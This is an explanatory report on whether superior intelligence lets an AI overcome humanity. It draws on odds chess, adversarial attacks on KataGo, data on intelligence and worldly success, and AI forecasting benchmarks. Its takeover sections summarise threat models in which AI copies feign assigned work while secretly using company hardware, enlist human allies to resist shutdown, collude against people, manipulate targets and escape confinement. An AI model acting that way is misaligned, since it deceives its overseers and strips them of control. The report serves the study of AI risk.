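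Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. Its performance rating, the strength its results would suggest in an ordinary tournament, was 2321. A master rated 2200 could therefore expect only about a third of the points with an extra rook. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and Kaufman thinks their official ratings probably understated their strength. If so, Leela's true performance was above 2321.

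*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a blitz challenge that ended in March 2026, in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 to make a winning score in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. The games began at three minutes each with no added time. After about 300 games, Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest players, and Kaufman allowed an extra second per move.

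Several grandmasters still failed to win the prize. Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating was above 2700, finally won it with a total score of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score with the extra second.

### How Leela wins without the pieces

Leela's first advantage is that it avoids exchanges. Kaufman explains that a player who is behind 9 to 8 is better off than one who is behind 5 to 4, because the missing point is a smaller share of the total. Smerdon, with the extra material, followed the same reasoning and traded everything he could. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler adds that playing the best moves in odds chess matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The side that is behind often has to sacrifice another pawn or two to get any winning chances, even though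 this makes its position objectively worse.

In Jerusalem, this led to positions that people could probably have handled one at a time but not for a whole game. People rarely lost to Leela through obvious blunders. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. Some players lost despite scoring 90–92%.

Leela's second advantage is a model of how people make mistakes. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, describe how they made the training data. A Leela network plays without a piece against a network that imitates human players, and the two never swap colors. A new network trained on these games therefore learns odds play for one side and human play for the other. Each new network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, even though the developers started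 from a network that already played superbly.

A good model of human play isn't enough if the program then searches for too long. An engine like Leela chooses a move by exploring a growing tree of possible continuations. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search shifts towards the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Suppose a person would grab a poisoned pawn 70% of the time. The search may start with roughly that estimate, but once it finds the refutation, it treats the pawn grab as very unlikely and the trap looks worthless. After enough searching, Leela has refuted all its own tricks and plays like a normal engine in a losing position.

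Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a way around this. The program searches each of the opponent's turns normally up to a set limit, then freezes the mixture of replies it has found and draws on that mixture from then on. Its own moves still benefit from the full search. In effect, the engine looks deeply for itself while assuming that its opponent looks only briefly. Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent:

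| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computation beyond a certain point made the engine worse at odds chess, but with search-contempt it kept improving the engine's play. The Leela bots gained about 150 rating points against people online. This is strong evidence that general chess strength and the ability to win from behind are partly separate skills. titotal had tested Stockfish on a task it wasn't built for, so the result is weak evidence of the most that intelligence could achieve with those pieces.

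Leela still loses when it is missing enough pieces, because even a skilled player can do little with almost none. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, written by an amateur, graphs the results of thousands of online games at larger handicaps. One commenter, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, played against Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights, and won after nine failed attempts, one of them a stalemate. The commenter thought that once Leela had only a few pieces left, it had so few possible moves that even a near-beginner could check each one for danger.

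The graphs' author also thinks online records make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many people try to play as fast as Leela does.

### What a rook is worth in rating points

Leela's results in Jerusalem can be used to express a handicap in rating points. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 155 points above the opposition. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating was 2321. Against titled players its performance rating was higher, at 2417, partly because it allowed weaker players early draws. Kaufman estimates that in classical games both sides should score 50% when Leela's opponent is rated about 2400 at rook odds or about 2600 at knight odds.

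VnExpress gives Leela's full strength as above 3600. From a baseline of 3600, playing without a rook lowers its rating by about 1,200 points, and playing without a knight lowers it by about 1,000. These totals are rough because the 3600 comes from games between engines and Leela played the humans at blitz speed. The 200-point difference between a rook and a knight is more reliable because both break-even points use official human ratings.

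The humans' thinking time mattered more than whether Leela gave up a rook or a knight. In 59 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the same bot, again without a rook, performed at a rating of 2909. That is almost 600 points above its classical result, and about three times what Leela gains by giving up a knight instead of a rook. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so the main change was how long the humans had to think. Kaufman notes that humans are usually estimated to play about 500 points worse in blitz than in classical chess, and that odds games seem to widen the gap. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people took more than 70 moves on average to win a game, and even a player with a clear advantage can easily run short of time in a game that long.

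How many rating points a handicap is worth depends on the players' strength, the time limit and how well the engine plays from behind, so no single conversion from material to rating points works for every handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* suggested about 70 rating points for each point of material. In the later Jerusalem report, Kaufman valued a rook at only about one point more than a knight in the starting position, but his break-even ratings for the two handicaps were 200 points apart. A 2020 estimate of how much material a superhuman chess player could give up would have been far too low by 2025, even though the rules were the same.

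### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

Go provides a counterexample in the other direction. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During training, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The final version won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

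The adversary that beat KataGo played Go badly enough to lose even to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only a move before the capture. Amateurs beat the adversary, KataGo beats amateurs, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number.

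One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher was the weaker player overall but won even after giving the bot odds of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares mock films in which a ten-year-old beats Carlsen with illogical moves that no professional would consider. Something close to this happened in Go, where amateurs could see mistakes that the program KataGo did not detect in some positions. A program can be far above human level on average and still have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

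Finding the weakness was much harder than using it. People had used KataGo since 2019, and no one was known to have exploited it this way. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the researchers needed a copy they could query freely and play against repeatedly. Defenders who got only one game against an unfamiliar opponent would have none of these advantages.

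KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The extra examples reduced the original adversary's wins to zero, but after further training the adversary won 92% of games. That further training used only 8% as much computation as the defense. A new adversary won 56% of games against a version of KataGo that had more training on such examples and searched very deeply.

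For the second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo trained against them. The final version beat every earlier adversary, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at a moderate search depth, with less than 5% of the computation. The third defense used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the same general kind of attack still worked. More search and more defensive training made attacks harder, but neither made the program safe. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, in which a program practices only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

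### From the chessboard to the world

In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can recruit allies. Some of these limits hold back the more intelligent player. A player who starts without a queen can't persuade an enemy bishop to change sides or invent a new piece halfway through the game. titotal points out that the real world has secrets, defections, new technology and many more possible strategies, which should all favor the more intelligent side. A reader of the post also objected that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to reveal itself when it was weakest. Chess players know from the first move that they are in a contest, but people might not notice a contest with an AI until it had gained the resources it lacked.

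Other features of chess help the engine. The players in Jerusalem had to work alone. If Stockfish had chosen their moves, they would almost certainly have won every rook-odds game, because Leela's approach depends on human errors. People facing a dangerous AI could use other AIs, if those AIs were on their side. The dangerous AI might also start with a handicap much larger than a queen. titotal imagines an AI that the world's combined militaries discover early, while it still relies on people for electricity and servers.

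Leela also practiced winning from behind over hundreds of thousands of games, under exactly the rules it would later play by and against realistic imitations of its opponents. An AI could learn a great deal about human error from written records, but it couldn't rehearse a conflict with humanity nearly as realistically. Losing also had no lasting consequences for Leela, whereas an AI might not survive a failed attempt to take control.

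Chess players lose if they leave the game, and in blitz they have little time to think. AI developers, however, can pause as long as they still control their systems and competitors aren't racing ahead. Extra time to think could help the weaker side more than a good deal of extra material, judging by the 600-point difference between blitz and classical chess.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares odds chess to AI control, the plan of keeping a capable AI confined while it does useful research. The handicap in odds chess stays fixed unless the human loses material during play, but people may give away their advantage over a confined AI. One of the paper's two reasons for doubting the plan is that when the AI falls short, its developers will keep making it smarter and giving it more tools, even as it looks more able to escape.

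## Highly intelligent people and worldly power

The cleverest people mostly don't run governments or large companies, though they would if intelligence brought power as reliably as skill wins chess games. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raises this objection, that "the physicists are not running the world," in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026).

Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that by this definition Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be the most intelligent people alive, and Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people rank nowhere near the top. Patel thinks power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump,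 for example, is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

The broad definition makes it true by definition that intelligence brings power. Only a narrower one lets us check.

### Power from tools and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the difference between capability and power. They think the debate about AI should focus on a system's power, meaning how far it can modify its environment, rather than its intelligence. Like Chapman, they credit knowledge, tools and institutions, rather than better brains, for the large growth in human power since the Stone Age. They see AI as another tool that adds to this power, so they would compare a capable AI with people who use AI rather than with unaided people.

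Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. In the first, an AI's growing capability gives it power, and in the second, the AI uses that power against people. Writers in Bostrom's tradition tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would intervene at the first step by restricting what AI systems can reach and do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

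*AI as Normal Technology* uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do the job better within five years. Narayanan, in slides of the same title, points to forecasts that the profession will grow for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be because of any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI. The example shows how slowly hospitals hand over work, but it is very little evidence of whether they could resist a system that sought control, because a program that reads scans isn't trying to gain influence.

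Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the term doesn't imply small effects. Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades, because organizations, laws and habits have to change before a new capability makes much difference.

Capability and power are distinct, but keeping them apart takes effort. A company that gives a capable system more access usually gets more work out of it, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. Even if capability never leads to power by itself, people may give capable systems power because it is profitable.

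### Test scores of top earners

Sweden is a good place to study how intelligent successful people are, because for decades its military tested nearly every young man at about 18. The cognitive test used a nine-point scale with an average of five. Each point was half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points, and the top 4% of men all got a nine.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores of 59,000 men with their later wages, averaged over the ages of 35 to 45. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in earnings.

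Luck could produce this pattern. A blog post, Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.*, describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which imaginary competitors go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Highly skilled competitors do well, but they are rare. Moderately skilled ones are so common that those who get lucky early can outnumber the highly skilled at the top. The most successful group is then less skilled on average than the group just below it.

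Some of the cleverest men may also have preferred other work. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers acknowledge this and mention academia as a field that is neither the best paid nor the most prestigious.

The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, ran the same analysis on roughly 350,000 Finnish conscripts. The results for the two countries are almost identical below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth, average ability in Finland keeps rising with earnings, and rises faster towards the top. Finnish men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored at the 68th percentile of ability on average, while those in the top 1% scored at the 80th. Terviö considers several explanations, including differences in how the two countries separate wages from investment income, but calls the discrepancy a mystery.

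Both analyses examine ability at different levels of earnings, whereas the argument about AI concerns what greater ability can win. When Terviö sorted the Finnish men by test score instead, average earnings rose at every level of ability, slightly faster near the top. So a plateau, even if real, would mean that most people with very high salaries got there with help from something else, not that extra ability had stopped helping.

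### Chief executives and politicians

Salaries are a poor measure of power, so we should look at people who run things. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used scores from the same Swedish tests for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. It also used each man's height and a psychologist's rating of his noncognitive ability, which covered traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

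In that period, 148 of the men headed companies with assets of more than about $1.3 billion. The median man among them scored higher in cognitive ability than 83% of the population, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, though physicians scored higher on average. He ranked higher in noncognitive ability, ahead of 92% of men. A combined score, which weighted each of the three traits by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, put him ahead of 95%.

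Higher ability improved a man's chances of running a large company. The top 4% in cognitive ability supplied 17% of the heads of large companies, so they were about four times as likely as the average man to get the job. The top 5% on the combined measure supplied about half, so they were roughly ten times as likely. But that top 5% contained more than 60,000 men, and only about one in 800 of them ran a large company during those years. Many of the others were trying to, since those in lower management outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to 1.

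Among chief executives, the three traits explained about 9% of the differences in pay, while company size explained 39%. Pay kept rising with cognitive ability even within the top 4% of scorers, whom the researchers split into four groups of about 1% each. This is some evidence against a ceiling, though the effect is small.

Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful local candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also outscored their siblings, by a margin 70% as large as their lead over the general population.

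In Sweden, doctors, lawyers and academic economists had higher cognitive scores than members of parliament, but the economists scored well below the politicians on the military's leadership rating. Swedish parties and voters seem to choose people who are fairly clever and good with others over people who are extremely clever.

A member of the Swedish parliament is one of 349 and has far less power than the argument about AI is concerned with. These studies measure ordinary success within institutions that limit what any one person can do. They provide little evidence about people who try to overthrow those institutions.

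### What a correlation of 0.3 allows

A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Correlations between test scores and worldly success are usually modest. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between cognitive scores and a measure of earning power after removing differences due to education, age and type of work, an adjustment that probably lowered the figure.

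Suppose the correlation between ability and success is 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. If we measure each in standard deviations from its average, then

predicted success = 0.3 × ability

If ability and success correlate at 0.3, someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, should on average be 0.6 standard deviations above average in success, ahead of about 73% of people. Individuals vary around that prediction almost as much as the whole population varies (a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95), so many people with an IQ of 130 will be less successful than the average person.

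The formula can also predict ability from success. A person in the top 0.1% for success is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. Their predicted ability is 0.3 × 3.1, or 0.93 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 114. The median head of a large Swedish company was at about the top 0.1% in income, and his score was equivalent to an IQ of about 114. The close match is partly a coincidence, since 0.3 is only an example. But the calculation undermines the objection that the cleverest people don't rule. We should expect rulers to be only moderately clever even if every extra point of ability helps, because extremely clever people are rare and many other things affect success.

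Correlations also shrink when everyone in a sample has similar ability, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If a company's staff varied half as much in ability as the general population, a correlation of 0.3 in the population would fall to about 0.16 among the staff, even though each extra point of ability was worth the same in both groups. If machines can far surpass people, all of humanity is a sample with a narrow range. A weak correlation among people therefore doesn't rule out an enormous advantage for something far outside that range.

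In a sample of 1.3 million men, the ablest should be about five standard deviations above average, but the Swedish scale can't distinguish him from anyone else in the top 4%. For a machine 20 standard deviations above average, the formula gives a success score of six, but nothing in the data justifies extending it that far. The benefit of extra ability could level off, as it does in noughts and crosses, or it could grow.

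The line greatly understates how much ability matters when it is extended far below the human average. The formula predicts that a creature ten standard deviations below that average would be about as successful as the least successful of 740 people. Chimpanzees, which must be far below the human range, have much less power than that, although they also lack legal rights, which higher test scores would not give them.

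In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed people who scored in about the top 1% for their age on tests of mathematical reasoning, typically by the age of 13. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues later found that even within this group, the top quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. Terviö cites a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

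In scientific and technical work, then, there is no sign that more ability stops helping at any point within the human range. But this is the kind of work most like the tests, and a patent gives its owner little power over other people. An AI that was much better at science would need a way to turn its discoveries into power, which inventors have often failed to do.

### Does intelligence include social skill?

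People who worry about superintelligence often reply that they mean a broader set of abilities than exams measure. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarizes what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". They include manipulating people, making money and planning better than any human, as well as hacking and research. A machine with all of these would have the political skills that some highly intelligent people lack.

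Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He doubts that current training will produce such a mind, because AI systems are getting smarter by practicing specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at those tasks is only loosely related to power.

The Swedish evidence partly supports the reply. Noncognitive ability was almost twice as important as cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive. It was measured by a psychologist's interview at age 18, which is a crude test of political skill, and a better test would probably predict more. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck may explain the rest.

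It is hard to decide which traits to count as intelligence. If we count everything that powerful people have, we are back to calling Stalin the most intelligent person in history. The reply can predict something only if we can measure an AI's social and strategic skill before it gains power.

Some sources of power aren't skills. A president who leaves office loses most of their power in a day without becoming less able. An AI would start without that kind of authority, so it would have to persuade people to give it some or find a way to manage without it. Under the broader definition of intelligence, it is more plausible that a superior AI could do one of these, but it would still have to do so.

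### A gap larger than any between people

Another reply is that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the hypothesized gap between people and a superintelligence. Clever people also live among others who are nearly as clever. A physicist who tried to seize control of a country would face thousands of opponents of similar ability, including some working for the government, while a superintelligence might face none.

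The size of the gap between a superintelligence and any human is a good reason not to use physicists' careers to predict how much power a superintelligence would gain. If the gap is large enough to rule out that comparison, the success of brilliant generals and company founders can't count as evidence for the argument either. The argument then has to rest on comparisons such as the one between humans and other apes.

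The reply also holds only if the capability gap is large. *Understanding AI* predicts that the first superhuman system will be only slightly better than the smartest people. The Swedish and Finnish figures are much more relevant to such a system, and they suggest that being somewhat smarter than everyone else improves the odds of success but does not come close to guaranteeing it. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore give this evidence more weight than someone who expects a sudden leap.

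### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. He supposes that around 2036 a company builds a system that can do roughly anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. He calculates, using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

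The copies would number more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number could reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

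The number of copies is the total computation used in training divided by the amount needed to run one copy for a year. If each copy needs ten times as much computation as Karnofsky assumes, perhaps because it reasons at length before acting, the same hardware could run a tenth as many copies. That would still be equivalent to a very large organization, with a few tens of millions of skilled workers.

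Karnofsky thinks the copies could keep people from switching off their servers by finding human allies to rent property for them, or by pretending to do their assigned work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. He also expects people to be using AI throughout the economy by then, possibly in robots and weapons too. Narayanan and Kapoor's restrictions on access are meant for this stage, so they and Karnofsky disagree largely about whether companies and governments would keep the restrictions.

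Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons to another essay. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, because hundreds of millions of copies that competed with each other, or reported each other to their owners, would be much less dangerous. Identical copies may find it easier to cooperate than people do, but they would also share weaknesses, just as the trick that beat KataGo would have beaten every copy of it.

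In this report's terms, Karnofsky's argument is mostly about resources. Each copy has to reach human level, because a billion chess engines could not run a factory. Once they do, their advantage comes from numbers, and no copy has to outwit anyone. The argument does not rely on the claim that a more capable side can win with fewer resources, since Karnofsky expects the AIs to end up with at least as many resources as humanity. It also avoids the objection about physicists, because physicists have never worked in a group of a hundred million with a single aim.

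One could call the whole population of copies a single, highly intelligent agent. Patel makes a related point about human groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a nation's average IQ is much more closely related to its success than a person's IQ is to their income. That comparison is hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.

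Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. Such firms could become very powerful even if none of their AIs were smarter than a good human employee. To limit their power, governments would have to monitor how much computing hardware and property the firms controlled, as well as their AIs' test scores.

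## Whether forecasting and persuasion have a ceiling

An AI that started without authority, money or weapons would depend heavily on predicting what people will do and persuading some of them to help. If it is possible to be far better at these skills than the best humans, an AI might see through a government's plans as easily as Stockfish sees through a club player's. If the best humans are already close to the limit, it would be about as good as an excellent intelligence analyst or diplomat, and would have to win in some other way, such as through better technology or sheer numbers.

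In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance for two reasons. People may already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence could never be very good at it, with picking lottery numbers as an extreme case.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion both have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. In 2025 they therefore predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".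 They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The words about self-interest matter a lot because, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, subjects in many tests of AI persuasion give up nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. They also admit that their prediction isn't fully precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. They expect AI to far outperform people at a few tasks, such as chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap, but they think speed is irrelevant in most areas.

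### The limit from chaos

Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue for a ceiling. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the place's historical climate.

Suppose the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every *τ* days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches *E*, the largest we can tolerate, which happens after

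T = τ × log₂(E / e)

days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds τ × log₂(1,000) days, or just under ten doubling times. If the error doubles daily and forecasts now last ten days, instruments a thousand times better would extend them to 20 days, and instruments a million times better to 30. A superintelligence could probably design better instruments and equations, but every ten extra days would require another thousandfold improvement. Quantum uncertainty eventually stops even that.

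People can still predict a lot about chaotic systems. In Paris, next July will almost certainly be warmer than January, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day that month. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In messier systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

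Politics is probably not chaotic in the way the weather is. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues of superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. They could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors about politics doubled every six days, those extra 240 days would be 40 doublings, and the superforecasters would have needed information about a trillion times more precise than ordinary forecasters had, which they did not have. So if errors in politics grow exponentially at all, they must take months to double, and the two-week limit on weather forecasts is little guide to how far ahead people can predict elections.

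Chaos may also limit persuasion. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behavior are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But cruder manipulation doesn't need such precision, and one reader of the essay replied that plenty of people are already good at it.

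### Acting without predicting

Other readers objected that power doesn't require much prediction. Pinball is chaotic, and nobody can foresee where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but expert players keep it in the parts of the table where they can still control it with the flippers. Roofs keep out rain whether or not anyone forecast it. A general who can't tell which of two bridges the enemy will cross can keep a reserve within reach of both.

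This is a good reply, but preparing for several outcomes takes resources. A reserve may never fight, and a commander with only one battalion can't keep a reserve. Preparation therefore most helps the side with more resources, and the AI in the takeover argument starts with fewer.

Steering a chaotic system takes less effort than forecasting it, because small causes have large effects and an agent that knew the system well enough could control it with very weak pushes. Commenters who doubted this pointed out that the agent would have to keep measuring and pushing, since its influence would fade once it lost contact. Opponents can also cancel its pushes by reacting quickly, or make some of their choices at random so that it can't anticipate them. One commenter suggested that if a manipulative AI needed continual contact with its target, a nature retreat would be enough to clear the person's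 head. If so, limiting an AI's contact with people would weaken its ability to steer them, even if its predictions remained excellent.

### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, trained people were clearly ahead at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The comparison used Brier scores, where lower is better. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

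The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known comparison, ForecastBench, which has two types of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so they depend more on judgment. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecast scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

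Early in 2026, superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November. In April, superforecasters were well ahead on market questions, scoring 80.3 to AI's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

By July, AI had largely caught up with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The superforecasters still had the highest overall score, 69.3, according to Lightning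 Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod's own model came fourth with 67.7.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones today's systems answer, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this approach in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

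The human score is also based on few questions. According to *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench's data, the superforecasters' 57 market questions carry as much weight as their 521 dataset questions. Their market score had fallen by then from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since April. Late results on old questions, or changes in the adjustment, must have caused the drop, which is slightly larger than their April lead over the best AI. The AI systems' scores may have shifted for the same reasons, so the drop doesn't show that they only seemed to catch up. But a human score that can move this much can't reliably show who is slightly ahead.

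Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time are more convincing. Metaculus regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters, or Pros, against a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score in each season, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
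| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Pros took the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

AI did even better in the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. Bots finished first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it.

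The forecasting half of the prediction has therefore barely held so far. AI has matched a team of trained people without clearly beating it. The bots should now stall at about this level if people are near the limit, and pull ahead within a year or so if they aren't. The change between spring and summer was too small to favor either view.

The condition about "simple automated tools" is becoming harder to apply. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that top human forecasters already use AI. A team of people who consult a superhuman AI forecaster might match it just by copying its answers, and that result would not be evidence about human limits.

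### How much room is left above the best forecasters

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to stall near the human level. The study found that when forecasting sports results and films' box office revenue, the markets' errors were only 3–6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. He suspects that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. In the sports study, smart forecasters beat a base-rate guess by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus Pros beat one by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, three times the improvement that the sports result would suggest is possible. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

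Alexander also estimated how much better the best possible AI could forecast than a prediction market. If the market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%, depending on which past advance he used as a guide. He calls the calculation napkin maths, and it could easily be wrong in either direction.

An edge of that size would be worth a lot to a trader who makes thousands of bets, and money is one resource a newly escaped AI would lack. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at one forecasting startup turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably played a large part. For a single decision, such as whether to prepare for an invasion next month, moving from 50% to 56% would seldom change what a government should do.

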